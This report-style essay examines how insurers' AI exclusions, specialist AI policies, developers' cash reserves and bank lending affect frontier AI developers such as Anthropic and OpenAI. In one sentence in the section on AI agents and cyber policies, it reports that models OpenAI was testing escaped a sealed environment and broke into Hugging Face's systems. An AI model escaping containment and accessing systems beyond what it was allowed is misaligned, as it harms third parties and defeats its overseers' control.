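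Fault is also hard to establish. Kenneally says people underestimate how difficult it is to tell whether AI caused a loss, and how much of it, because AI is now embedded in so many systems. Insurers often don't know which customers use it. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, insurers admitted that most of their answers were based on opinion rather than data.

AI agents, which act without step-by-step instructions, make this worse. Some cyber policies cover only the acts of a "user". If that means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. ISO had confirmed eleven days earlier that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

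These reasons differ from the reputational motive that Carradori and colleagues found in coal. The AI exclusions do not depend on whether the public dislikes a customer, and they remove cover for a dentist's chatbot as well as a developer's. Insurers also use AI in their own claims and underwriting departments, which suggests they do not regard it as disreputable. An insurer that drops its AI exclusion breaks no public promise, so it can cover AI again whenever it thinks the price is right.

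Insurers may have reasons for excluding AI beyond those they state. An insurer that removes AI from its standard policy can charge separately to add it back, as happened with cyber insurance, and Jones Day expects insurers to try this. Lam defended exclusions by arguing that without them underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". If so, exclusions let insurers keep customers they might otherwise refuse.

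### Who loses cover

Most businesses that lose cover are ordinary users of AI. Of the 4,078 filings that Trades Coverage found, 3,955 concerned types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. A builder whose policy has an AI exclusion may also have trouble winning work, because project owners check bidders' insurance, according to Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*.

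Exclusions could still put pressure on frontier developers if customers responded by using less AI, demanding better contract terms or choosing a safer model. So far there is little sign of this. Kenneally thinks most companies that have lost AI cover don't know it, so they would have no reason to change what they buy. In a survey of more than 1,000 contracting industry leaders, 38 percent reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17 percent in 2025, while insurers were filing their exclusions. Customers who do know seem more inclined to buy extra insurance than to give up AI. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for explicit generative AI cover.

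Customers have little leverage over contract terms. According to CSIS, even large companies accept liability terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have only a handful of developers to choose from.

The present exclusions also give customers no reason to prefer a safer model, because a business that switches to a more reliable chatbot has the same exclusion as before. The coal withdrawals were similar, in that mines with good safety records lost their insurers as often as mines with bad ones. Insuraviews expects some insurers to restore cover for AI use that a customer discloses and can have audited. Customers would then have a reason to ask developers for evidence about their models, and developers might have to provide it to keep those customers.

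For now, customers may be able to keep their cover by bargaining. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive, and that some insurers may choose to cover AI for a higher premium. A large company with several insurers competing for its business can probably get an exclusion narrowed or removed, but a small contractor who buys a standard package probably can't.

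### Insurers that sell AI cover

Other insurers have already begun to sell the cover that standard policies exclude. Munich Re has sold insurance on the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees on an accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse. In March 2026 its subsidiary HSB launched AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses, which the shop in the example above could have bought. HSB illustrated the policy with a chatbot-written installation guide that causes water damage.

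Several sellers of AI cover are start-ups. Armilla, which is backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers up to $25 million per customer in losses from hallucinations and underperforming models. AIUC offers up to $50 million. Testudo entered the market in January 2026 with cover for larger companies that face lawsuits over generative AI. Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Among established insurers, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June.

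Much of this cover is narrow. AXA XL's AI endorsement, launched in 2024, protects companies that develop or run their own generative models but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. QBE covers fines under the EU AI Act only up to 2.5 percent of the policy limit. Trades Coverage reported in August that contractors could not replace the lost cover with an "admitted" product, which is one from an insurer licensed in their state that uses wording filed with the regulator.

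PYMNTS reports that stand-alone policies have limits from $2 million to $50 million, with premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. These limits would cover the flooded kitchen many times over, but even the highest is less than half of what Wolf River wants from Google and a small fraction of Anthropic's settlement. Small users of AI can therefore replace excluded cover most easily, provided they know they need it, while the cover that frontier developers would need is much scarcer.

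Unlike coal, AI is attracting new insurers because they expect it to grow. Their caution comes mostly from uncertainty that claims data could reduce. The exception is the risk of many customers failing together, which more data would help measure but not remove. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by AIUC in July, argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

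## How much insurance frontier developers have and need

Specialist AI policies pay at most about $50 million, a small fraction of what a frontier developer could owe after losing one large lawsuit. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. According to Dey's summary of the article for Reuters, another source put the figure much lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI could face. Reuters could not confirm the report. The figure concerns only emerging AI risks, so OpenAI may also have other insurance.

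Insurers have enough money to cover much larger losses. Trout notes that American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, the money left after they set aside funds for expected claims. A single Fortune 500 company can buy several billion dollars of cover for its buildings, cargo or injured workers, according to CSIS. Frontier developers can get a few hundred million dollars at most, because insurers cannot estimate the losses and fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

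Trout reported in 2025 that brokers expected the ordinary policies of developers and their customers to pay for most AI losses seen up to then, including small accidents such as chatbots inventing facts. Insurers have since begun to remove some of that cover by adding AI exclusions. The Geneva Association compared 14 kinds of AI loss with eight types of business insurance, and CSIS counts cover as available for only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited for nine. The other 90 are excluded, although many of those would never have been covered. Cyber policies, for example, don't normally pay for injuries caused by faulty products.

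OpenAI has considered self-insuring with its investors' money, and Dey reports that it has discussed setting up a captive. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives since the 2010s for some of their cyber and platform liabilities, according to CSIS. A captive keeps money for claims separate from money for research and can buy reinsurance directly. If reinsurers also refuse cover, the captive can pay out only what its owner has put in.

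### The copyright settlement

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with a group of authors is an example of a developer's losses exceeding its insurance. The settlement is five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover. Anthropic is paying in installments, and it made the first of two $450 million payments on August 19, 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which cites a report to the court by the authors' lawyers. The second is due by September 25, 2027, or 30 days after a "qualifying funding event" if that comes sooner. If Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 counts as one, the payment is due in December.

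Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that insurance did not pay the whole settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Nobody outside the company seems to know how much insurers paid. The Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was using some of its own money, and EconoFact found it unclear how much.

A larger policy might not have closed the gap, because the case concerned books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites, and liability policies often exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Anthropic could afford whatever share it paid itself. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so the entire settlement equals about eight days of sales.

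### What developers have told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus describing the main risks to its business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is the fullest public account so far of how a frontier developer sees its own insurance.

Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warned that a single insurer, or the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). More capital would solve a lack of capacity, but an insurer without expertise would still not know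 what to charge or which precautions to ask for.

Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, according to Sellers. An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's losses, and developers indemnify business customers against some intellectual property claims. Suppose a publisher sues 1,000 of a developer's customers over text that its model wrote, and each customer loses $2 million. If an uncapped indemnity covers these claims, the developer owes $2 billion. Insurance policies always have limits, so none can fully match an uncapped indemnity. In practice, the customers depend on the developer's own wealth.

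Prospectus warnings are weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, because lawyers include remote dangers to protect the company from later lawsuits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers most of the prospectus boilerplate and thinks Anthropic played down the danger. The warnings are still informative when compared with those of coal companies. Coal companies said that losing insurance could threaten their operations, whereas the insurance warnings reported from Anthropic's prospectus are about losses too large for insurers to pay, which would hurt the company only if a disaster happened.

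OpenAI offers nothing comparable yet. It confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*) and does not appear to have published one since.

SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026, told investors in its May prospectus that it does not typically insure its satellites, payloads or launch vehicles, the personal finance site Moneywise reported. It also has no "key person insurance" on Elon Musk, which would pay the company if he died, although it described him as the driving force behind its success, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). Other companies routinely buy both kinds of cover. SpaceX's AI business faces copyright lawsuits over how xAI built its Grok models, and the parent company is used to bearing large losses without insurance.

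### Cover compared with cash

Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages, his estimate of the most insurance any company could buy. A company with too few assets to pay the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof, and it has less reason to avoid causing harm.

In 2025 Trout judged that a sudden liability of that size would probably bankrupt the start-ups, whose main assets were staff and software. He thought Anthropic might be an exception because it was the most likely of them to raise more money from investors who stayed calm. He was less sure about OpenAI, which might also raise the money unless its investors panicked and tried to sell.

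Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year and its value at $60 billion, and both are much higher now. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At the revenue Trout used, $20 billion was ten years of sales, but at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 it is less than four months of sales.

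Cash matters more than sales, because a company cannot pay damages with revenue it has already spent on computing and salaries. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz calculates from the October prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. He attributes most of its reported loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year to an accounting rule that increased the liability for certain notes as the company's value rose. On his reading, the business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months.

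| | Amount | Share of Anthropic's $131 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Highest limit on a specialist AI policy | $50 million | 0.04% |
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks, highest reported figure | $300 million | 0.2% |
| August 2026 payment to the authors | $450 million | 0.3% |
| Whole copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 1.1% |
| Most cover any company could buy, by Trout's estimate | $20 billion | 15% |

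Anthropic could therefore pay the largest loss that private insurers would cover and keep about $111 billion. Its November share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders were due to sell about 3 percent of the shares and keep the proceeds, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. If that proportion held, the company received about $79 billion before fees, for a total of roughly $210 billion, less whatever it has spent since.

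Even so, Anthropic could be judgment-proof in a large enough disaster. If a court awarded $300 billion, its cash and $20 billion of insurance would fall about $70 billion short. Anthropic might try to sell more shares, but investors would be valuing a company that had just caused a disaster, so the $1.5 trillion figure is a poor guide to how much it could raise. Anthropic also needs its cash for computing, on which it has promised to spend $895.4 billion, according to Rijo. If the company failed, its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left.

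The people who most need Anthropic to carry more insurance are the potential victims of a very large accident, but $20 billion of coverage would help them only a little. Anthropic can pay for the losses that insurers are willing to cover from its own funds.

### Whether anyone requires the cover

No American law appears to require frontier developers to insure against harm done by their models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risks from AI but do not require insurance against them. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear power plants must. Trout also favors a carefully designed insurance requirement for catastrophic risks. The coal mines that closed after losing their insurers faced a similar requirement as a condition of their permits.

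Customers' contracts do require some insurance, such as general liability and cyber policies. CSIS says business customers routinely refuse suppliers that cannot prove they are covered. But a customer usually asks for a certificate showing an ordinary policy with an ordinary limit. It does not ask for billions of dollars of cover against AI disasters, which no insurer sells.

Suppose a hospital group's contract requires a software supplier to carry $10 million of general liability insurance. A developer whose policy has that limit but also an AI exclusion might still satisfy the hospital with a valid certificate, unless the hospital's lawyers read the exclusions or the contract forbids them. The hospital would then have proof of a policy that doesn't cover the harm the hospital is most likely to worry about. If every insurer refused the developer, it would have no certificate and would have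 to persuade the hospital to accept a captive insurer or a promise backed by the developer's own cash.

Most large customers would probably agree, since they already accept harsh liability terms from the few frontier developers. Government agencies and regulated businesses may have less freedom, because their own rules can require suppliers to have an outside insurer. A refusal by all insurers could therefore cost a developer some contracts even if it had plenty of money. Nothing suggests that insurers are considering such a refusal. They have excluded AI losses but still sell the policies that customers ask to see.

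### Directors without insurance

Anthropic also told investors that its directors' and officers' insurance was becoming more expensive, according to Sellers. A stock market listing usually raises the cost, because people who buy newly issued shares can sue directors personally over misleading statements in the prospectus. Anthropic's directors have made public statements about safety, future models and government policy, and investors could challenge any of these statements if the share price fell.

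Neither federal securities law nor Nasdaq requires a listed company to carry directors' and officers' insurance. If Anthropic lost it, the company could still reimburse its directors for most legal costs. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a company generally cannot reimburse a director for damages or a settlement in a lawsuit that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. A bankrupt company may be unable to reimburse directors for anything.

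A rich company can find ways to fill these gaps. Delaware has allowed companies to protect directors through a captive insurer since 2022. In 2019, Tesla judged insurers' prices too high and declined to renew its directors' policy. Musk agreed to provide similar protection from his own fortune for a year, and Tesla's shares continued to trade normally. But directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive, and they may be less willing to confront someone who is guaranteeing their personal finances.

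Losing directors' insurance would matter most when a developer recruits independent directors. A founder with billions of dollars in shares has a strong reason to stay on the board without insurance, while an outsider who would risk personal savings for a modest fee has much less. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, to help balance profit against the company's public mission. If insurers refused to cover Anthropic's directors, the trust would have a harder time finding good candidates, while the founders would keep their 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The refusal might therefore weaken a safeguard inside the company without slowing its work.

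A partial refusal is more likely. W.R. Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion would leave a frontier developer's directors without cover for nearly every claim investors are likely to bring. The rising price suggests insurers are still willing to sell Anthropic cover, but the terms are not public.

### Which developers a refusal would hurt

A refusal puts pressure on a company when the law or a contract requires the service, few others will supply it, changing supplier is slow, and the company cannot use its own funds instead. For frontier developers, supply is clearly scarce, at least for insurance against large AI losses. Only a few hundred million dollars of cover appears to be available, and much of it could disappear if a handful of insurers left the market.

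The other conditions mostly don't hold for the richest developers. Customers require only ordinary policies, which insurers still sell. Replacing a lost AI policy could take months, since insurers would have to study the developer's models before quoting a price. A mine has to stop if it loses its required cover, but a developer could keep training and selling its models, at greater financial risk, until it found another insurer or started a captive insurer.

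Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, can cover its losses from its own funds, and so can Anthropic unless the disaster is enormous. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to CBS News, and already goes without insurance that other companies would buy. OpenAI is harder to judge because, without a public prospectus, outsiders cannot compare its cash with its obligations. In 2025 Trout cited an estimate that OpenAI had lost $5 billion in 2024, and the company has grown enormously since.

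Smaller developers would suffer most. Trout estimated annual revenue at about $30 million for the French company Mistral and about $100 million for Cohere in 2025. A single settlement the size of Anthropic's would have ruined either of them. Smaller developers also have less bargaining power when a customer asks for proof of insurance, because the customer can more easily go elsewhere. If insurers refused the whole industry, some of their customers would probably move to Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which train the most capable models.

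## Whether lenders could hold back frontier developers

A rich frontier developer can do without insurance against large AI losses, but not without computing. Anthropic held about $131 billion before it listed its shares, and it has promised to spend $900.9 billion through 2045, most of it on computing. That total comes from the amended prospectus of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Mowshowitz put the figure in the October prospectus at roughly $800 billion. Somebody has to pay for the buildings and chips years before Anthropic's payments cover their cost, and much of that money is borrowed.

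### Who pays for the computing

Developers raise a great deal by selling shares. Anthropic's November listing brought in $81.3 billion, including shares sold by existing holders. Earlier that month, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

Revenue covers a growing share of developers' costs. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, up 1,300 percent in a year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It spent $2.4 billion serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research. But about 80 percent of the revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. OpenAI was further from covering its costs in 2025, when it had revenue of $13.07 billion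 and costs of $34 billion, about half of them paid to Microsoft. These figures come from leaked accounts summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic has $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after September 2026, about equal to a year of sales at its third-quarter rate. It expects to incur roughly $381 billion more by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. Sales would have to grow by some 70 percent to cover that. If Anthropic sold nothing, its cash would pay for about two years of commitments. Lenders would gain power over the company only if its sales fell far short and it used up that cash.

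Anthropic does borrow some money directly. Before the listing, it was about to enlarge its revolving credit line to $15 billion, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Amazon, which sells computing to Anthropic, had also lent it $8 billion through notes that convert into nonvoting shares. Amazon has promised a further credit line that becomes available in stages as it delivers the computing.

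The companies that rent computing capacity to the developers do most of the borrowing. *AI investment risk* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted $296 billion of bonds issued by the largest cloud companies in 2026 up to mid-November, when it had originally forecast $250 billion for the whole year. The bank expects $440 billion in 2027. *Banks are pulling back* (Mills, Axios, 2026) reports that debt pays for about a third of capital spending on AI. The rest comes mainly from the cloud companies' own profits. Smaller firms rely much more on debt, especially the neoclouds, which buy advanced chips and rent out the computing.

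### How far lenders have pulled back

Global issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Mills. Monthly totals vary widely because a single large deal can be worth tens of billions of dollars, but several other signs also suggest a decline.

Some banks that had been lining up to finance AI deals now say they are reluctant to take on more, even when Anthropic or Google guarantees the debt, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Its sources said the mood had changed within days. The Nasdaq 100 share index had just fallen 6.4 percent in one day, and Democrats had swept the midterm elections. In Texas, where many builders have sites, the newly elected Democratic governor has called for an immediate halt to data-center construction, according to *中期选举后“黑天鹅”真要飞* (2026) from the Chinese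 financial news agency 财联社.

Other banks have reached the caps they set on lending to one industry so that a single slump cannot ruin them. In July the French bank Crédit Agricole hit its ceiling for data centers and tried to sell about $19 million of a Hong Kong loan, according to *香港数据中心贷款出售案 凸显银行融资上限* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The asset manager Voya Financial has begun to restrict its holdings tied to long AI contracts. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive has confirmed that the bank is tightening credit. The category of property loans that includes data centers has grown in three years from 8 to 12 percent of the bank's commercial real estate lending.

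In November the Dutch bank ING offered 12 data-center loans worth about $500 million for auction. International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026) called it unusual to auction so many data-center loans together, though banks routinely sell loans to manage their balance sheets. With loans from the French bank Société Générale, the total came to as much as $800 million, according to *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報). That is tiny compared with the cloud companies' bonds.

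Some banks keep the loans and pay others to bear part of the risk. JPMorgan and Citigroup have been looking for investors to do this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026). Barclays buys credit insurance, which pays the bank if the borrower defaults. The insurer typically covers 20 to 50 percent of a loan and charges 50 to 70 percent of what the bank expects to earn on that part. Suppose a bank lends $1 billion, expects to earn $20 million a year from it, and insures 40 percent. It would pay $4 million to $5.6 million of the $8 million it expects to earn on the insured part. More than 70 insurers now offer this kind of cover for large projects. Insurers are therefore taking on the risk that AI borrowers will default while excluding harm caused by AI from ordinary liability policies.

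Investors have also raised the interest they charge. On five-year, A-rated bonds backed by data centers, the spread (the extra interest above a benchmark rate) rose from 1.95 percentage points early in the year to 2.57 in the latest three months. On $10 billion of debt, that adds $62 million a year, which Anthropic earns in about eight hours. The increase hurts weaker borrowers much more. Yields on the bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, went above 15 percent in October. About $18 billion of bank loans for one Oracle campus fell to prices that traders see as a sign of distress.

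Borrowers have mostly found the money elsewhere. Nebius, another neocloud, dropped a planned bond sale in October and took a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup the same month. Oracle sold shares and bonds in November, then announced that it had all the funding it needed for its contract with OpenAI, including credit from its suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Oracle has good reason to reassure its investors, and it told reporters in advance that any account to the contrary would be wrong, according to Dina's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (2026). Still, the size of the sale shows that bond and share investors were willing to fund a project that some banks wanted to leave. Anthropic's record share sale came ten days after Reuters described the banks' reluctance.

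### What the lenders were worried about

Nearly all of these lenders were worried about getting their money back. Chris Poggi, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that "debt investors' books have become full". Lenders also doubt that customers will ever pay enough for AI. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion from it. Executives at Regions Financial, an Alabama bank, said they were preparing for a slowdown in AI spending the way they would manage any other concentration of loans (Ni 2026, *How one bank is managing the risk that AI spending dries up*).

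Their behavior fits that explanation. Barclays insures its AI loans so that it can make more of them, which a bank that thought frontier AI was wrong or too dangerous would not do. An investor with a moral objection would not come back for another half a percentage point.

Central banks' warnings have also been about financial risks, not about what the models might do. The Bank of England modeled a 45 percent fall in American share prices, which would cut UK output by 2.2 percentage points. The Bank of Korea warned that technology companies invest in AI start-ups that then buy the same companies' products, which makes real demand hard to judge. European Central Bank officials are considering a review of data-center lending that could include inspections of how banks estimate cash flow and value collateral, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Considers Review of Banks' Data Center Lending Risks*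 (2026).

None of these reports describes a bank, private lender or bond investor refusing an AI borrower on safety or moral grounds. Some may have done so privately. Reuters did not name the reluctant lenders, and American banks now have political reasons to record only credit concerns.

Public disapproval has had more effect when it threatened repayment. *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) reported in August that local opposition was not slowing the biggest lenders, though it was making them rethink their risk management. After the elections, lenders began to fear that officials would delay or stop construction. A data center that opens late collects rent late, so voters' dislike of data centers matters even to a bank that has no opinion about them. Most of the protesters are worried about electricity, water and land, but a law that restricted the training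 of dangerous models would frighten lenders in the same way, perhaps more, because it could leave finished buildings without a use.

### From a bank to OpenAI

One of the loans in ING's auction shows how far a bank usually stands from a frontier developer. It helps to pay for a very large campus in New Mexico, part of Stargate, the data-center program of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In outline, the arrangement works like this:

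1. ING and other lenders finance the company that builds the campus. ING's share is $25 million.
2. The building company leases the campus to Oracle.
3. Oracle supplies computing from the campus to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI pays Oracle out of its revenue and the money it has raised from investors.

The payments that repay ING travel back along the same chain. OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays rent, and the building company pays its lenders.

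The lenders have the most power before they sign. If enough of them refused, the building company would start late or build less, and OpenAI would lose capacity it expected to use a few years later. This would not affect the models it already runs, and OpenAI would have time to look for space elsewhere, unlike a coal mine that loses its insurer.

Once lenders have committed the money, a bank that changes its mind can do little except sell its share of the loan. If another investor buys ING's $25 million share, the building company still has its loan and OpenAI may not notice. A low sale price would matter somewhat, because it would give other banks a reason to charge more to finance the next campus.

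Oracle can interrupt the chain of payments more easily than any single bank can. According to 财联社, it has sent the building company a notice invoking force majeure, a clause that excuses a company from obligations it cannot meet because of events outside its control. If the notice delays the rent, the lenders have to wait for their money, even if OpenAI is doing well.

In some deals the frontier developer is the tenant. Anthropic has leased about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus from TeraWulf for twenty years, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. It also leases Google's chips from a company set up to buy them with about $35 billion of debt. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, but Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of the debt. Forkast points out that the main notes therefore depend on Broadcom's credit rating, not Anthropic's, and counts $71 billion of such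 debt in all, including a second deal that is still preliminary. Investors who hold the guaranteed notes can expect repayment even if a disaster bankrupts Anthropic, so they have little reason to ask how carefully it tests its models, though holders of the other $6 billion or so have more.

### Conditions in the loan

A lender can also demand a say in how the borrower behaves through covenants, which are promises in the loan contract that the borrower must keep until it has repaid, such as holding a minimum amount of cash. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can usually demand early repayment or charge for a waiver. A covenant could in principle concern safety.

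The terms that lenders now examine discourage restraint by making it more expensive for a developer to pause. According to Reuters, lenders are checking construction deadlines, service obligations and the conditions under which big technology customers could cancel. A lender wants the customer to keep paying whatever happens. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic stopped training for six months because a model had behaved dangerously, it would still owe these payments as its suppliers delivered the capacity, and it might have less revenue to pay them with.

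Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX shows that a looser contract is possible. It costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it on ninety days' notice. Lenders like such contracts less, because a customer that can leave in three months gives them little assurance that a long loan will be repaid.

A lender that wanted to promote safety could restrict how a building is used, as commercial leases often do. For example, a bank could agree to finance a data center campus only if nobody trained a model there without an outside safety test. The company building the campus would have to write that condition into Oracle's lease, and Oracle would have to write it into OpenAI's contract. Any of them could refuse and look for another lender. Even if they all agreed, OpenAI could train the model at a different campus and use this one to answer customers' questions. The bank would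 also need someone able to judge the test and a way to check what the computers were being used for.

A covenant in a loan to the developer itself would avoid most of these problems, because it would apply wherever the developer trained its models. It would most naturally go in a revolving credit line like Anthropic's. Anthropic could cancel its $15 billion line if it disliked the terms, though, since the line equals only about 7 percent of the cash it held after its listing. A developer short of cash would find it much harder to refuse such terms.

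Suppliers lend on different terms because they want the developer to grow. Amazon's credit line lets Anthropic borrow more as it expands and Amazon delivers more computing. Amazon also receives notes or shares when Anthropic draws on the line, which gives Amazon a further interest in Anthropic's rapid growth. A disaster might hurt both companies, but Amazon is unlikely to insist that Anthropic slow down.

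Lenders are probably in a stronger position now than at any time since the boom began, because many borrowers need money and many banks are close to their lending limits. A group of banks could use this position to ask for outside testing or quick reports of serious incidents, which would be a small burden for an honest borrower. But the banks that Reuters describes have used their position to protect their cash flow.

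### How AI borrowers differ from coal companies

Coal companies could not replace all the money that banks withdrew. AI companies are better placed in most respects.

| | Coal | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of money | Mostly banks and the bonds they arrange; many banks have exit policies | Banks, bond and share investors, private funds, suppliers; none of the limits reported in late 2026 was an exit policy |
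| Growth | US output falling for years | Borrowing for AI infrastructure by late July 2026 was nearly double the total for 2025 |
| Cash | Small companies depend on loans | Largest developers and cloud companies hold or earn tens of billions; neoclouds are heavily in debt |
| Government interest | Some governments phasing it out, others defending it | National governments want it for economic and military reasons; some state and local officials want to stop data centers |

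The AI industry's growth may matter most to whether lenders could hold back developers. A bank that stops financing AI gives up fees from some of the largest loans and share sales in the world, whereas coal is a small and shrinking business for banks. Its rivals would also take the customers it dropped. Lenders are more likely to agree to stay away if the boom ends badly, but they would then be reacting to their losses, and a safer developer would find it almost as hard to borrow as others.

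AI is more vulnerable than coal was in one respect, because AI borrowing is so large that some lenders have already reached their limits. Other lenders can replace those that refuse on moral grounds only while they have room to lend more. A refusal would therefore do more damage now than in 2025, when banks were still competing to lend.

If lenders held back, neoclouds and independent builders would suffer first. They resemble coal companies much more than OpenAI or Anthropic does, because they have heavy debts and few customers. In coal, too, the smaller companies lost the most borrowing. But a developer can survive the loss of a neocloud. Anthropic's contract with CoreWeave is worth a reported $6.8 billion, about a fortieth of what it has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If lenders abandoned the neoclouds, developers would depend more on those three, which can pay for much of their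 construction out of profits. Anthropic is also planning its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It could then borrow against them directly, which would give lenders a closer relationship with it than they have now.

Google DeepMind is the hardest developer to pressure by refusing credit. Its owner, Alphabet, builds its own data centers, designs its own chips and sells spare capacity to Anthropic. Lenders that refused to finance rented capacity could therefore help Google against OpenAI.

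### Government credit

If private lenders refused, a government could lend directly or provide a backstop, a promise to pay losses that private lenders won't bear. A bank with such a promise would have little financial reason to refuse a developer, and banks that objected on principle would be easier to replace.

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help the company finance its chips. She withdrew the suggestion within a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. They said this while private lenders were eager to lend. Officials might reconsider if a collapse in AI lending threatened the wider economy, or if they feared losing ground to China.

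The government has already helped indirectly. That same month the Energy Department lent $1 billion toward restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy for its data centers. Such loans reduce how much private lenders must provide for electricity, but they don't pay for chips or training models. Foreign governments have gone further by buying shares. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of Stargate's first investors, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Like the Turkish state banks that kept lending to high-carbon industries, these funds answer to governments with their own reasons to support the AI industry.

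A U.S. government rescue would face obstacles. Officials generally need Congress to authorize and fund loan guarantees, and the existing energy loan programs cannot simply pay for AI training. Democrats will control the new Congress from January 2027, and lenders took their victory as a sign that oversight of data centers would become stricter. A rescue would also be awkward to defend to voters who do not want a data center nearby.

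A government that guaranteed the debt could set conditions that private lenders have not used, such as outside safety tests before each payment. A developer that depended on the guarantee would find those terms hard to refuse. But the government would be offering the guarantee because it wanted the computing capacity built quickly, so it would be reluctant to withhold the money when a test went badly.

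## Whether conditions of cover could make developers more careful

Lenders could attach safety conditions to the loans behind frontier AI, but so far they have asked mainly for steady payments. Insurers have more experience telling customers how to behave. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia that encouraged people to build in brick, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Car insurers later paid for crash tests and lobbied for airbags. Trout, Dattani and Kvist hope insurers will do the same for AI. All three have a commercial interest in this, because Dattani and Kvist founded the AI insurance company AIUC and Trout works there.

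### When insurance reduces harm

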